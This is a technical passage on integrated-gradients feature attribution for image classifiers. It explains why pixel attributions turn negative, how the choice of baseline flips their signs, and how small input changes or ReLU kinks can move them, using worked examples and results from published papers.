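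Their remedy, Guided IG, replaces the straight line with a path that depends on the model. At each step it moves only the 10 percent of unfinished pixels with the smallest absolute derivatives towards their input values. Pixels with large derivatives move later, ideally after those derivatives have shrunk. The attributions still add up to the change in output. But because the path depends on the model, the attributions for the sum of two models may not equal the sum of their separate attributions.

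A different path can also change the sign. In the example F = −x₁ + 1.5·x₁·x₂, the derivative for x₂ is zero while x₁ is zero, so a version of Guided IG that moves one feature at a time would raise x₂ first. The derivative for x₁ is then +0.5 throughout its rise, giving x₁ an attribution of +0.5 instead of −0.25. This matches the removal effect only because x₁ moves last, since moving it first would give it −1.

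Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, also trace noisy attributions in the image background to the same flat stretches of the straight-line path. Their path starts at the input and repeatedly changes it to bring the network's internal representation closer to that of an image from another class. This makes the score fall quickly, so less of the path lies in flat regions.

Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024), in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, checked whether the classifier's confidence rises steadily along the line at all. They used a rank correlation that equals 1 if the confidence never falls. For standard integrated gradients, the average was 0.88 for Swin-T, between 0.69 and 0.76 for four other networks, and only 0.28 for EfficientNetV2-S. Wherever the confidence falls, at least one pixel must be making a negative contribution. The converse doesn't hold, since a steadily rising output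 is compatible with many negative pixels. (The formula in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) ties the sign more closely to such falls, because at each step every feature's contribution takes the sign of the change in output.)

The negative pixel attributions from flat stretches are correct values of the integral, because the model does respond to those pixels at reduced brightness. But a user who asks about the finished photograph may not care how the model responds to a version at 60 percent brightness.

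### Too few steps and summed colour channels

Some negative signs are numerical errors. Let F = x₁ − 1.5·x₁·x₂ + 1.5·x₃·x₄, with all four features going from 0 to 1. The exact attribution of x₁ is 0.25. Software that approximates the integral with two steps, sampling the line at α = 0.5 and α = 1, computes derivatives of 0.25 and −0.5 for x₁ and averages them to −0.125.

Checking the total does not reveal the error, because the other three computed attributions are −1.125, 1.125 and 1.125, and all four add up to exactly 1, the true change in output. Sampling the middle of each step, at α = 0.25 and α = 0.75, gives the exact answer here because every derivative changes at a constant rate along the line. In a real network the derivatives are less regular, and a user can only add steps until the signs stop changing.

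In a colour image, each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and the method gives each its own attribution. To draw a map, Sundararajan and colleagues aggregated the attributions over the colour channels. If a pixel's red, green and blue attributions are 0.30, −0.25 and −0.10, they sum to −0.05, and the map shows a weakly negative pixel even though its largest attribution is positive.

The sum is a valid attribution for the pixel as a whole, and it preserves completeness. It does not show that every colour value in the pixel lowered the output, or that the pixel hardly matters. Wang and colleagues report that early gradient maps used the largest absolute value instead. Here that would give 0.30, which shows that the pixel matters but discards the sign. Shrinking a map to a lower resolution has a similar effect to summing, because it averages neighbouring pixels of opposite sign.

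### Removing the negative pixels

If negative pixels are evidence against a class, blacking them out should raise its score. Few published experiments seem to have tested this directly for integrated gradients. The common removal tests have a different purpose. The one Sarpong and Commey describe removes the features with the largest attributions in magnitude and measures the drop in the prediction. These can include both strongly positive and strongly negative features, whose effects on the output can offset each other when they are removed together.

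Another common test, "Positive & Negative", has a misleading name. *Learn to Rank* (2026) describes the "negative" half as removing the lowest-ranked regions first, whatever their sign, and tracking the classifier's accuracy. The result is good if accuracy stays high, but that would show that these regions are unimportant, not that they had been lowering the score.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) examined negative evidence separately and reports that covering it raised the target output in one test. But on Inception V3, a larger image classifier, all the gradient-based methods predicted the sign poorly.

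The closest recent test with detailed numbers is by Eriksson and colleagues, although it used other attribution methods. They trained a classifier to recognise 200 bird species and selected images for which the second most probable species had a probability above 0.1. For each of the top two species, they computed a signed map with GradCAM, which weights the activations in a late layer of the network by their gradients. They then kept only the positive or only the negative regions and blurred the rest, altering the same number of pixels for each map they compared. They measured the probability of the mapped species relative to the other of the top two, averaged over images.

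| Species explained, and its relative probability on the full image | Regions kept | Map computed from the logit | Map computed from the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable, 0.712 | positive | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Most probable, 0.712 | negative | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Second most probable, 0.288 | positive | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Second most probable, 0.288 | negative | 0.402 | 0.199 |

If the signs are right, keeping only the negative regions should lower the species' relative probability. This happened for both species when the maps were computed from the probability, but with maps computed from the logit, the second species' relative probability rose from 0.288 to 0.402. Two other attribution methods gave almost the same result (0.390 and 0.393), as did replacing the other regions with zeros or average values instead of blurring them.

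Part of that rise may reflect lost information, since a classifier that can no longer tell two species apart should give each a relative probability near 0.5. Lost information can't explain the results for maps computed from the probability, because keeping the negative regions moved the second species further from 0.5, to 0.199. The signs in those maps therefore predicted the direction of the change. But the experiment tested large regions in a late layer, and the result may not hold for single pixels in an integrated-gradients map.

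Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, measured how much unfamiliar inputs distort removal tests. They set a network's weights by hand so that its logits were the number of pixels of each colour. Since they knew which pixels mattered, they could compare the true accuracy ranking of attribution methods with the ranking from a removal test. The rank correlation was 0.61 for a test that deletes pixels and 0.42 for one that inserts them. When they made the network respond erratically to unfamiliar colours, as trained networks often do with unfamiliar inputs, the correlations fell to 0.47 and 0.02. If blacking out pixels with negative attributions raises the score, the network could likewise be reacting to an unnatural image.

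### Does a negative value count against the class?

Choi and colleagues interpret the sign in the usual way, taking a negative value to mean that removing the pixel increases the probability of the target class. This is correct for models without interactions between features, provided that the attributions are computed for the probability and that removing a pixel means resetting it to its baseline value. Each feature's attribution then equals the amount by which removing it lowers the probability.

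Zhang and colleagues' hand-built network also shows that negative evidence can be real. In that network, a red pixel adds nothing to the logit for "mostly blue", but it raises the logit for "mostly red" and so lowers the probability of "mostly blue". A method that reports only positive contributions would miss this. However, finding the relevant pixels is easier than finding their signs. DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, passed the researchers' test when they ignored the signs and failed it when they scored positive and negative pixels separately. Integrated gradients passed only when the baseline was the true background colour.

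*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) makes the strongest case against using the sign to predict how the output will change. It proves that, for any method with completeness and linearity, a feature's attribution need not contain any information about how the model behaves near the input. With one feature, for example, the attribution is F(x) − F(x′). A flexible enough model can rise or fall around x and still take any value at x′, so a user who sees only the attribution can't tell which way the output will move.

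The theorem concerns the worst case over a rich class of models, and trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore look at the average case for a simple class, axⁿ − x at x = 1, where a follows a standard normal distribution. They state that the attribution and the derivative have different signs more than a quarter of the time. That figure depends heavily on the baseline. For n = 2, the signs differ 31 percent of the time if the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, 15 percent if it is 0, and 2 percent if it is always 0.8. In the last case, the average of the baseline's nth power lies between 1/2 and 1, as they require, so their bound must need a further assumption.

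Their experiments on trained networks are more relevant. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and took 20 test examples per network. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and asked whether the output was higher on average after an increase or a decrease. Predictions based on integrated gradients were close to random guessing. For images, the plain gradient did no better, which suggests that the poor results are partly due to the question itself, since a pixel's effect over such a range may be tiny or change direction. The experiments are strong evidence against using the sign to decide whether to brighten a pixel, but weaker evidence against using it to predict the effect of blacking the pixel out, which is a much larger change and ends at the attribution's baseline.

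Interactions between features are the main obstacle to predicting the effect of removal from attributions, and they matter less for a region than for a pixel. Suppose the model is a sum of single features and products of two different features, measured from the baseline. A pixel's attribution then differs from its removal effect by half of its interactions with all other pixels. A region's total attribution differs from its removal effect by only half of the interactions between the region and the rest of the image, because products inside the region count in full in both. In the retina network, the negative total for a lesion's interior would therefore be a better guide to the effect of blacking out the interior than the sign of any one pixel's attribution. The total could still mislead if the network relies on the contrast between the interior and the edge, because blacking out the interior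 would change that contrast.

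## How does the choice of baseline change the sign?

Suppose a model's output is the brightness of one pixel, F = x, and the pixel's value is 0.4 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The pixel's attribution is +0.4 with a black baseline and −0.6 with a white one. The mean attribution over all baseline values between 0 and 1 is −0.1, because the average baseline value is 0.5. The derivative is +1 throughout, so the model responds to the pixel in the same way in all three cases.

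The sign of an attribution depends on the direction of the change from the baseline to the input. For example, changing a pixel from black to its actual grey raises the output by 0.4, while changing it from white to the same grey lowers the output by 0.6. No pixel can be brighter than a white baseline, so with that baseline, a pixel that always raises the output when it gets brighter can only have a negative or zero attribution.

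The path-averaged gradient is +1 here for both baselines. *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) recommends examining the displacement and the path-averaged gradient separately. Its example is a classifier that distinguishes healthy people from Alzheimer's patients, with the volume of the hippocampus (a brain region) as one feature. The sign of the path-averaged gradient shows whether a larger volume moves the prediction towards "healthy", on average, along the line from baseline to input. The attribution has the same sign only if the person's volume is above the baseline. Many users avoid the problem by keeping only absolute values. Morasso and colleagues accept this for finding the main features in ordinary image tasks, but not for medical work, where the direction matters.

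A feature at its baseline value gets zero attribution, so a map can miss important features. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) illustrates this with a model that predicts a patient's risk from blood sugar and other measurements. If the baseline is all zeros and a patient's blood sugar is 0, blood sugar gets zero attribution, even though that level would be fatal. Similarly, Zhuo and Ge found that the map for a photograph of a Doberman, computed with a black baseline, missed the dog's black fur and gave attribution to the white background instead. A baseline of any other single colour has the same problem with pixels of that colour. The path-averaged gradient avoids this problem because it can be nonzero even for a feature that stays constant along the path.

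### The baselines of other features

The sign of a feature's attribution can also change when only another feature's baseline value changes. In the earlier example F = −x₁ + 1.5·x₁·x₂, with input (1,1) and baseline (0,0), x₁ gets −0.25 because x₂ is small on most of the line. If the baseline is (0,c) instead, x₂ averages (1 + c)/2 along the line, so the derivative with respect to x₁ averages −1 + 0.75(1 + c). The displacement of x₁ is still 1, so its attribution is −0.25 + 0.75c, which changes sign at c = 1/3.

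| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| (0, 1/3) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0.6) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The sign of x₁'s attribution differs among the four baselines, even though the output is exactly zero at all of them. Common advice is to choose a baseline with an output close to zero, so that the attributions explain the whole prediction. However, the output at the baseline fixes only the total of the attributions, which is 0.5 in every row.

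Each pixel in an image may interact with many others, so changing the baseline's background from black to grey can flip the signs of attributions to pixels on the object, even if the baseline stays black at those pixels. Separating displacement from path-averaged gradient doesn't prevent this, because the path-averaged gradient changes sign.

### What counts as an absent pixel

A baseline is supposed to represent the absence of a feature, but an image classifier needs a value for every pixel. The usual baselines differ in the value they substitute.

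**Constant colours.** A black baseline treats a pixel as absent when it has no light, and a white baseline treats it as absent when it has full light. If the baseline is the mean colour of the training images, pixels darker than the mean have negative displacements and brighter pixels have positive ones. Two pixels with the same positive path-averaged gradient can then have attributions of opposite sign, even though brightening either pixel would raise the output on average along the line from the baseline to the image.

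**A blurred copy of the image** gives each pixel a baseline value that is a weighted average of the pixel and its neighbours, so the displacement is positive where the pixel is brighter than its surroundings. Sturmfels and colleagues note that this favours fine detail, because a pixel similar to its neighbours gets little attribution. The width of the blur can change the sign. For example, suppose a pixel of value 0.4 lies in a small dark patch on a bright background. A narrow blur might give it a baseline value of 0.25 and a wide one 0.7, so for F = x its attribution would be +0.15 or −0.3.

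The **maximum-distance image** sets each pixel to whichever end of the brightness range is farther from its original value, so no pixel has zero displacement. Sturmfels and colleagues object that this baseline doesn't represent missing information, because it contains a lot of information about the original image. It can also flip an attribution's sign when a pixel's value crosses the middle of the range. For F = x, a pixel of value 0.49 has a white baseline and an attribution of −0.51, while a pixel of value 0.51 has a black baseline and an attribution of +0.51.

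A uniform-noise baseline gives an absent pixel a random brightness, with every value equally likely. For F = x, a single random baseline gives a pixel of value 0.4 a negative attribution whenever the baseline value is above 0.4, which happens with probability 0.6.

One way to choose baselines is to add Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ to the input. This differs from computing attributions for noisy copies of the input. Positive and negative displacements are equally likely, so the attributions for F = x average to zero. For F = x², the average is x² minus the mean of (x + noise)², which is −σ² for every x. For any smooth model, a feature's average attribution is −σ²/2 times a weighted average of the model's second derivative with respect to that feature near the input. The sign of the average therefore depends on how the output curves with the feature, not on whether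 it rises or falls.

Sturmfels and colleagues restrict the noise to valid pixel values, so this baseline approaches uniform noise as σ increases. For F = x and a pixel of value 0.4, the average attribution therefore moves from about 0 towards −0.1. The article's printed formula for the Gaussian case omits a minus sign. This does not affect the article's maps, which show absolute values, but a signed map made with the formula would have every sign reversed.

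The baseline can be a training image, so that an absent pixel takes the value it has in that image. Unlike independent noise, training images preserve the relationships between neighbouring pixels. For a linear model, averaging the attributions over all training images gives the same result as using the mean image as the baseline. For nonlinear models, the results can differ, even in sign.

**A counterfactual image** lacks the evidence that separates the input's class from another class. It can be a real photograph from the other class, but then the displacement is just the difference between two photographs. Zhuo and Ge consider this a source of noise because the two are unrelated. They instead use the altered copy of the input at the end of their path. For a linear model whose internal representation is the score itself, this alteration lowers the score by moving every pixel against its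 gradient. The displacement from baseline to input then has the sign of the gradient at every pixel, so no attribution is negative.

| Baseline | Value for a pixel of 0.4 | Attribution for F = x |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0.4 |
| White | 1 | −0.6 |
| Mean training colour, if 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Narrow or wide blur, in the example above | 0.25 or 0.7 | 0.15 or −0.3 |
| Maximum distance | 1 | −0.6 |
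| Uniform noise, averaged | 0 to 1 | −0.1 |
| Weak Gaussian noise, averaged | close to 0.4 | about 0 |
| Training images, averaged, if their mean is 0.5 | varies | −0.1 |
| Counterfactual with a lower score | below 0.4 | positive |

### Averaging over baselines

Averaging attributions over many baselines avoids dependence on one arbitrary baseline. Expected gradients, a widely used version, draws the baselines from a distribution, usually the training data. To save computation, it samples one random point on the line between each baseline and the input. The attributions add up to the output at the input minus the average output at the baselines. Sturmfels and colleagues observed that this total converges more slowly than with a single baseline, because the average runs over both the baselines and the points on the lines.

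Averaging attributions over baselines cancels those of opposite sign. If F(x) = x and the pixel x is 0.4, a baseline of 0.2 gives an attribution of +0.2 and a baseline of 0.6 gives −0.2, so the average is zero even though the model uses only that pixel. A user who wants magnitudes gets 0 by taking the absolute value after averaging, but 0.2 by taking it before.

Averaging over baselines can also hide differences in sign. In the interaction example, if c is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the average attribution of x₁ is +0.125, but a third of the baselines give a negative value.

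Averaging over too few random baselines makes the sign partly random. For F(x) = x at x = 0.4, with baselines drawn uniformly from [0, 1], the exact average attribution is −0.1. The estimated average is positive about 22 percent of the time with five baselines, 14 percent with ten, and less than 0.1 percent with a hundred. The error is largest relative to the attribution for pixels close to the average baseline value.

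Expected gradients give every sampled baseline the same weight. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Integrated Gradients for Feature Attribution*, argue that some baselines produce better explanations of a given image and should get more weight. For each baseline, they compute the attributions and count how many of the highest-ranked pixels they must mask to halve the classifier's score. The baseline's weight is inversely proportional to that number.

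One experiment compared weighted and equal averages on six image classifiers, using 5 to 10 baselines per image. One measure was the average score remaining as pixels were removed in order of attribution, where lower is better. Weighting reduced it from 0.045 to 0.029 for ResNet-50 and from 0.082 to 0.062 for DenseNet-121, and the reductions across the six networks ranged from 24 to 35 percent. This test favours the weighted method because a similar masking test determines the weights. A more independent measure was the overlap between the highest-ranked pixels and the outline of the object. Weighting increased it from 0.390 to 0.447 for ResNet-50 and by at least 10 percent for every other network except VGG-19, where the printed means rose 7 percent, from 0.427 to 0.457.

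Neither measure tests signs, and the weights can determine them. In the F = x example, the average is +0.1 if the baseline of 0.2 gets three quarters of the weight and −0.1 if the baseline of 0.6 does. Tran and colleagues also state a theorem that a feature gets a non-zero attribution if it differs from at least one baseline and the derivative with respect to it is non-zero somewhere on the line from that baseline to the input. Their proof overlooks that attributions from different baselines can cancel. With baselines 0.2 and 0.6, the only pixel has to be masked in both cases, so the weights are equal and the average attribution is zero.

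### Does a neutral baseline exist?

In cost sharing, the natural baseline is an order for nothing, which costs nothing. Tran and colleagues argue that machine learning has no equivalent, so no baseline is truly neutral. Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines without naming a best one, and Zhuo and Ge report that researchers have reached no consensus. Even so, two recent proposals define neutrality by the model's output instead of the input's appearance.

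Morasso and colleagues call a baseline neutral if it lies on the decision boundary, where a two-class classifier gives both classes a probability of 0.5. Among the boundary points that resemble the training data, they recommend the one closest to the input. Their search starts at the input and steps towards randomly chosen training examples of the class that the classifier currently considers less likely. The steps get shorter as the probability approaches 0.5. Repeating the search produces many boundary points, and the user picks the one nearest the input.

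Switching from one neutral baseline to another can change an attribution's sign. Take a classifier with the logit 2x₁ − x₂ and the input (1, 1), where the logit is 1. The baseline (0, 0) lies on the decision boundary and gives attributions of 2 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. The boundary point nearest the input is (0.6, 1.2). Using it as the baseline gives displacements of 0.4 and −0.2, so the attributions are 0.8 and 0.2. Both pairs of attributions sum to 1, but x₂'s attribution changes from negative to positive.

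When the baseline is the nearest point on the decision boundary, the line from it to the input and the gradient there are both perpendicular to the boundary. Each feature's displacement therefore has the same sign as its derivative at that point, so their product can't be negative. In a linear model the derivatives are constant along the line, so no attribution is negative.

Morasso and colleagues expect only positive attributions in general, but the geometric argument covers only the start of the line. A counterexample is F = (x₁ + x₂)·e^(2(x₂ − x₁)) with input (1,1). The output is zero only where x₁ + x₂ = 0, so the nearest boundary point is (0,0). At a fraction α of the way from there to the input, the derivative for x₁ is 1 − 4α. This averages −1 over the line, so the attribution is −1 for x₁ and 3 for x₂.

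Their experiments used networks trained on four synthetic datasets. Two had two features, one had three, and the last consisted of 2,500 simulated brain images with 5,290 pixels, 53 of them informative. In the examples they present, the nearest boundary point gave only positive attributions, while random or more distant baselines gave mixed signs. They regard the mixed signs as corrupted, particularly when the line from the baseline to the input crosses the boundary several times, but those attributions are correct for their own baselines. A map with only positive values also can't show which features counted against the class, or whether a high or a low value of a feature counted in favour of it. The path-averaged gradients are needed to determine this.

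*Canonical Integrated Gradients* (Hentschel, 2026) defines a neutral prediction as the best one to make without any information about the case. For regression this is the average outcome, and for classification it is the frequency of each class. That frequency can differ from 0.5, and choosing one or the other as the baseline prediction can change the sign of the attributions' sum. Suppose 5 percent of patients have a disease and a model gives one patient a probability of 20 percent. The attributions add up to +0.15 if the model predicts 5 percent at the baseline, but to −0.30 if it predicts 50 percent there.

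Users who agree on the neutral prediction can still choose different baselines, because many inputs usually produce that prediction. In Hentschel's example, F = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, both features follow a standard normal distribution, and the average output is 2. With baseline (b₁, b₂), the attributions are (x₁ − 1)² − (b₁ − 1)² for x₁ and x₂ − b₂ for x₂. The baselines (1,2) and (−1,−2) both give the neutral output of 2. For the input (0,0), the first baseline gives attributions of 1 and −2, and the second gives −3 and 2. Both pairs add up to −1, but each feature's attribution changes sign.

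Hentschel therefore averages over the neutral inputs that occur in the data. In practice, he weights each training example by how close its prediction is to the neutral one, then adjusts the weights so that the average prediction is exactly neutral. In a simulation with a million observations, the average attributions were 0.44 for x₁ and −0.44 for x₂, while expected gradients gave about 0 for both. The difference arises because x₂ is on average 0.44 higher in neutral inputs than in typical ones. The roughly 17 percent of inputs whose x₂ lies between 0 and 0.44 therefore get a positive attribution for x₂ from expected gradients and a negative one from Hentschel's method.

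For the input (−0.2, 0.2), where the output is 1.64, three standard choices give three different combinations of signs:

| Baseline | Average output at the baseline | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean input, (0,0) | 1 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| All training inputs, averaged | 2 | −0.56 | 0.20 |
| Neutral training inputs, averaged | 2 | −0.12 | −0.24 |

The mean input isn't a neutral baseline, because a nonlinear function's average output usually differs from its output at the average input. With either of the other two baselines, the attributions sum to −0.36, but x₂ receives a different attribution from each.

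The dispute is partly about what has to be neutral. A neutral output is well defined once users adopt a convention, and Hentschel's method gives a reproducible set of reference inputs for it. But a neutral output doesn't determine the signs of the attributions, so the choice among inputs that produce it needs a separate justification. Hentschel argues that the reference inputs should be realistic, and Morasso and colleagues add that the baseline should be close to the input. Hentschel also accepts that other questions need other references, and suggests using accepted applications as baselines to explain why a lender rejected an application instead of accepting it.

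### How much does the choice matter in trained models?

Published comparisons of baselines mostly measure which features rank highest, not which signs change. In 2020, Sturmfels and colleagues tested baselines on Inception-v4, an image classifier, and plotted only the absolute values of the attributions. For 1,000 correctly classified photographs, they ranked the pixels with each baseline, replaced the highest-ranked ones with a mean or blurred value, and tracked the logit of the correct class. Training images and uniform noise gave better rankings than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also replaced pixels with blurred values, which suggests that a removal test can favour baselines that represent missing pixels the same way it does. When the researchers removed a box around each map's centre of mass, all baselines performed about equally and only slightly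 better than random maps. They used one blur width and one noise level, which they called somewhat arbitrary.

Hentschel compared four baselines on a network that recognises handwritten digits in 8-by-8-pixel images with 98.1 percent accuracy. He averaged each pixel's absolute attribution over 540 test images and correlated these averages between baselines. The correlations among the mean image, expected gradients and his own method were about 0.99, but the black baseline's correlation with each of them was only 0.75 to 0.77. This is probably partly because the digits have black backgrounds. A black baseline gives background pixels zero attribution, although the absence of a stroke can help distinguish one digit from another.

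Attributions for individual images differed more than these averages suggest. Expected gradients and Hentschel's method agreed on the most important pixel in only about 55 percent of images, and the median cosine similarity between their attributions was 0.95. At that similarity, two maps with the same norm differ by about 32 percent of that norm, so pixels with small attributions could easily have opposite signs.

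The differences were smaller for a network that Hentschel describes as nearly linear, which predicts house prices in Ames, Iowa. For 1,465 houses, the median cosine similarity of his method was 0.990 with expected gradients and 0.988 with the mean baseline. The most important feature still differed for 17 to 20 percent of the houses. He concludes that attributions often change only modestly between reasonable baselines. The baselines he considers reasonable all stay close to the data, so that conclusion doesn't extend to black or white images.

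The widest recent comparison is in an appendix to *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, which tests twelve baselines on two image classifiers, EVA-02 and ResNet-101. The baselines were five constant colours, two noise images, and one blurred and four scrambled versions of the image. One measure was the overlap between the highlighted region and the object, scored from 0 to 1.

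| Baseline | Overlap, EVA-02 | Overlap, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros (the default) | 0.132 | 0.162 |
| All ones | 0.121 | 0.157 |
| Mean of each colour channel | 0.123 | 0.156 |
| Blurred image | 0.097 | 0.154 |
| Uniform noise | 0.091 | 0.166 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.032 | 0.158 |

Constant colours gave similar results on both networks. Gaussian noise reduced the overlap by three quarters on EVA-02 but hardly reduced it on ResNet-101. A random constant colour for each image matched the other constants on overlap, but on ResNet-101 it made the maps about a hundred times more sensitive to small changes in the input.

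These results don't establish how the baseline affects the signs of integrated gradients. The comparison didn't measure signs, and it tested the paper's method, which uses squared gradients to divide up each change in output and never multiplies by the displacement from the baseline. With integrated gradients, switching from a black baseline to a white one reverses the sign of every pixel's displacement, except for fully black or white pixels, where one of the two displacements is zero. The close agreement between the all-zeros and all-ones baselines may therefore be specific to the paper's method.

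## How far can a small change of the input move the attributions?

Suppose the baseline stays fixed but every pixel of the input changes slightly, for example because of camera noise. A pixel's attribution is its displacement from the baseline times its path-averaged gradient. The noise changes the displacement directly. It can also change the average gradient, because the path from the baseline now ends at a different point and passes through slightly different images.

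### A bound on the change

Let δ be the change in the whole input, δᵢ the change in feature i, and ‖δ‖ the length of δ (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). Let dᵢ be the displacement of feature i before the change, and Aᵢ(x) its path-averaged gradient for the input x. The change in the attribution then splits into two parts:

IGᵢ(x + δ) − IGᵢ(x) = δᵢ × Aᵢ(x + δ) + dᵢ × [Aᵢ(x + δ) − Aᵢ(x)]

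The part with δᵢ comes from the changed displacement. If the model has Lipschitz constant L_f, every partial derivative is at most L_f in magnitude, and so is any average of them. This part is therefore at most L_f|δᵢ| in magnitude.

The part with dᵢ comes from the changed path-averaged gradient. At the same α, the points on the old and the new line differ by αδ. If L_g is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, the derivatives at these points differ by at most L_g·α‖δ‖. The average of α from 0 to 1 is ½, so

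|IGᵢ(x + δ) − IGᵢ(x)| ≤ L_f|δᵢ| + ½·L_g·|dᵢ|·‖δ‖

The factor ½ reflects the fact that both lines start at the same baseline and are a full δ apart only at the end.

The bound contains the length of the whole perturbation, so a pixel's attribution can change even if the pixel itself doesn't. This length can be large even when no single change is visible. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Changing each by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, gives a perturbation of length 1.52, while changing one value from 0 to 1 gives a perturbation of length 1.

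An attribution keeps its sign if its magnitude exceeds the bound:

|IGᵢ(x)| > L_f|δᵢ| + ½·L_g·|dᵢ|·‖δ‖

In the interaction example F = −x₁ + 1.5·x₁·x₂, with baseline (0,0) and input (1,1), x₁ has an attribution of −0.25. If x₂ rises by t and x₁ stays fixed, δ₁ is zero, L_g is 1.5 and the bound is 0.75t. The bound reaches 0.25 at t = 1/3, so the sign can't flip before x₂ reaches 4/3. The exact attribution is −1 + 0.75x₂, which is zero at x₂ = 4/3 and positive beyond it, so the bound is tight in this example.

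The bound is often much looser than this. If x₁ falls from 1 to 0.9 and x₂ stays at 1, the attribution of x₁ moves only from −0.25 to −0.225. On the unit square L_f is 1.80, so the bound is 0.18 + 0.075 = 0.255. This exceeds the attribution's initial size of 0.25, so the condition does not rule out a sign flip.

A sharper condition treats the two factors separately. The sign holds if neither the displacement nor the path-averaged gradient changes sign, which is certain when

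|δᵢ| < |dᵢ| and |Aᵢ(x)| > ½·L_g·‖δ‖

This version doesn't use L_f, and it holds whenever the earlier condition does. In the example, |A₁| is 0.25 and the right-hand side is 0.075, so the change of input can't flip the sign of A₁.

With a black baseline, a valid pixel value can't fall below the baseline, so an attribution can change sign only if the path-averaged gradient does. With a grey baseline of 0.5, a pixel that darkens by a single brightness step, from 128/255 to 127/255, crosses the baseline and its attribution changes sign, although the attribution was already close to zero.

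### Two published versions

Lundstrom and colleagues prove a result of this kind for all valid inputs. Let feature i range from aᵢ to bᵢ, let M be the largest magnitude of its partial derivative, and let the gradient have Lipschitz constant L. For a fixed baseline, the attribution of feature i is Lipschitz in the input, with a constant of at most M + L|bᵢ − aᵢ|/2. Their proof uses the same split but replaces |δᵢ| with the length of the whole perturbation and replaces the displacement with the feature's full range. In the interaction example on the unit square, M is 1 and L is 1.5, so the theorem gives an upper bound of 1.75, while the true constant for x₁ is 1.25.

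The other half of their theorem shows that integrated gradients may fail to be Lipschitz in the input if the model contains ReLU or max functions.

For a one-layer model F = H(w·x), Bhusal and colleagues bound the change in the whole map, measured as the length of the vector of attribution changes:

‖IG(x + δ) − IG(x)‖ ≤ (sup|H′|·‖w‖ + ½·sup|H″|·‖w‖²·‖x − x′‖) × ‖δ‖

We can take L_f = sup|H′|·‖w‖ and L_g = sup|H″|·‖w‖², where sup|H′| is the steepest slope of the activation function and sup|H″| is its largest second derivative in magnitude. For a logistic unit with weights 2 and −1, baseline (0,0) and input (1,1), the factor in brackets is 0.56 + 0.34 = 0.90, so a perturbation of length 0.1 can change the map by at most 0.09. Raising x₂ from 1 to 1.1, for example, moves the attributions from 0.462 and −0.231 to 0.469 and −0.258, a change of length 0.028.

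The bound is informative about magnitudes only, because in a one-layer model a sign can flip only if the feature crosses its baseline value.

The bound multiplies the curvature of the activation function by half the distance from baseline to input. Bhusal and colleagues describe this dependence on distance as benign, which is debatable for images. A 224 by 224 colour image whose values have a root mean square of 0.5 is 194 units from black, so the bound multiplies the curvature by 97.

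### Why ReLU networks escape the bound

The gradient of a ReLU network jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, so L_g doesn't exist. For example, the function F = |x₁ − x₂| can be computed with two ReLU units, one for x₁ − x₂ and one for x₂ − x₁. Its derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ are 1 and −1 where x₁ is larger, and −1 and 1 where x₂ is larger.

With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0.99), x₁ is larger all along the line, and the attributions are 1 and −0.99. With input (0.99, 1), x₂ is larger instead, and the attributions are −0.99 and 1. Both signs flip, although each feature changes by only 0.01 and the output stays at 0.01.

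Smaller perturbations don't help. For the inputs (1, 1 − ε) and (1 − ε, 1), each feature differs by ε but each attribution differs by 2 − ε, so the ratio grows without limit as ε shrinks. Lundstrom and colleagues use the same function to prove the negative half of their theorem. (Their printed proof swaps the signs of the two attributions, which doesn't affect the size of the jump.)

By completeness, the sum of the attributions changes by exactly as much as the output does. This change is at most L_f‖δ‖, even for a ReLU network, so large changes in single attributions must cancel.

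A kink makes the attributions jump only if the line from baseline to input runs along it. For F = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) with baseline (0,0), the line to (1,1) crosses the kink at α = 0.5, where both derivatives change from 0 to 1, so each feature's attribution is 0.5. Moving the input to (1.01, 1) shifts the crossing to α = 0.4975, and x₁'s attribution rises only to 0.5075. The gradient jumps at the kink, but the attribution changes gradually because it averages the gradient along the line.

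This suggests a different bound for ReLU networks. Let p be the share of α values at which some unit is on for one line and off for the other. Elsewhere the two gradients are identical, and where they differ, each derivative changes by at most 2M. Therefore

|IGᵢ(x + δ) − IGᵢ(x)| ≤ M|δᵢ| + 2M·p·|dᵢ|

For max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), p is 0.0025. For |x₁ − x₂| it is 1, because both units switch along the entire line.

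The worst case arises naturally in ReLU networks without bias terms (the constants that units add to their weighted sums). Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive α multiplies every unit's value by α, so no unit switches on or off between a baseline of zero and the input. The gradient is therefore constant along the line, and the attribution equals the displacement times the gradient at the input. Averaging along the line doesn't smooth out the gradient's jumps, so they all appear in the attributions.

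Bias terms move the kinks away from the baseline, which replaces the jump with a steep slope. For F = |x₁ − x₂ + 0.01| with x₁ = 1, the attribution of x₁ is 1 when x₂ is 1.01, 0 when x₂ is 1.02 and −0.5 when x₂ is 1.04. The attribution is Lipschitz in this case, but the constant is about 200.

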